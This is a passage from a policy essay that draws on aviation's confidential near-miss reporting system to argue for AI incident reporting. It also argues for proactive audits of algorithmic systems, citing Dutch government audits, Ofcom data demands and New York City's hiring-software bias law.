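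Aviation adopted confidential reporting because of a crash. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a Virginia mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach, and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. They told United, but no system passed the warning to other airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator, which can punish pilots, does not learn who wrote the reports. It also waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

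A voluntary near-miss reporting system for AI could collect cases in which a safeguard stopped a dangerous answer just in time. SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel, but these provisions are designed for whistleblowing rather than routine near misses. Voluntary reports also wouldn't show how often near misses occur.

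Audits are the best way to find harms that nobody knows to report. When the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by the Dutch government in 2022, six failed to meet basic requirements, exposing the government to risks such as bias and unauthorised access. The auditors could find these failures because they chose the systems and could demand the records. Ofcom can also require data from platforms, and Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that a court rejected the companies' claim that such requests were disproportionately burdensome.

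New York City's law on hiring software shows the problem with making audits depend on complaints. Since July 2023, employers who use such software have had to publish the results of yearly checks for racial and gender bias. The city department that enforces the law received only two complaints in two years, according to a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. Rejected applicants rarely know that software made the decision, so regulators should audit employers even when nobody has complained about them, choosing some at random and others because their software screens large numbers of people.
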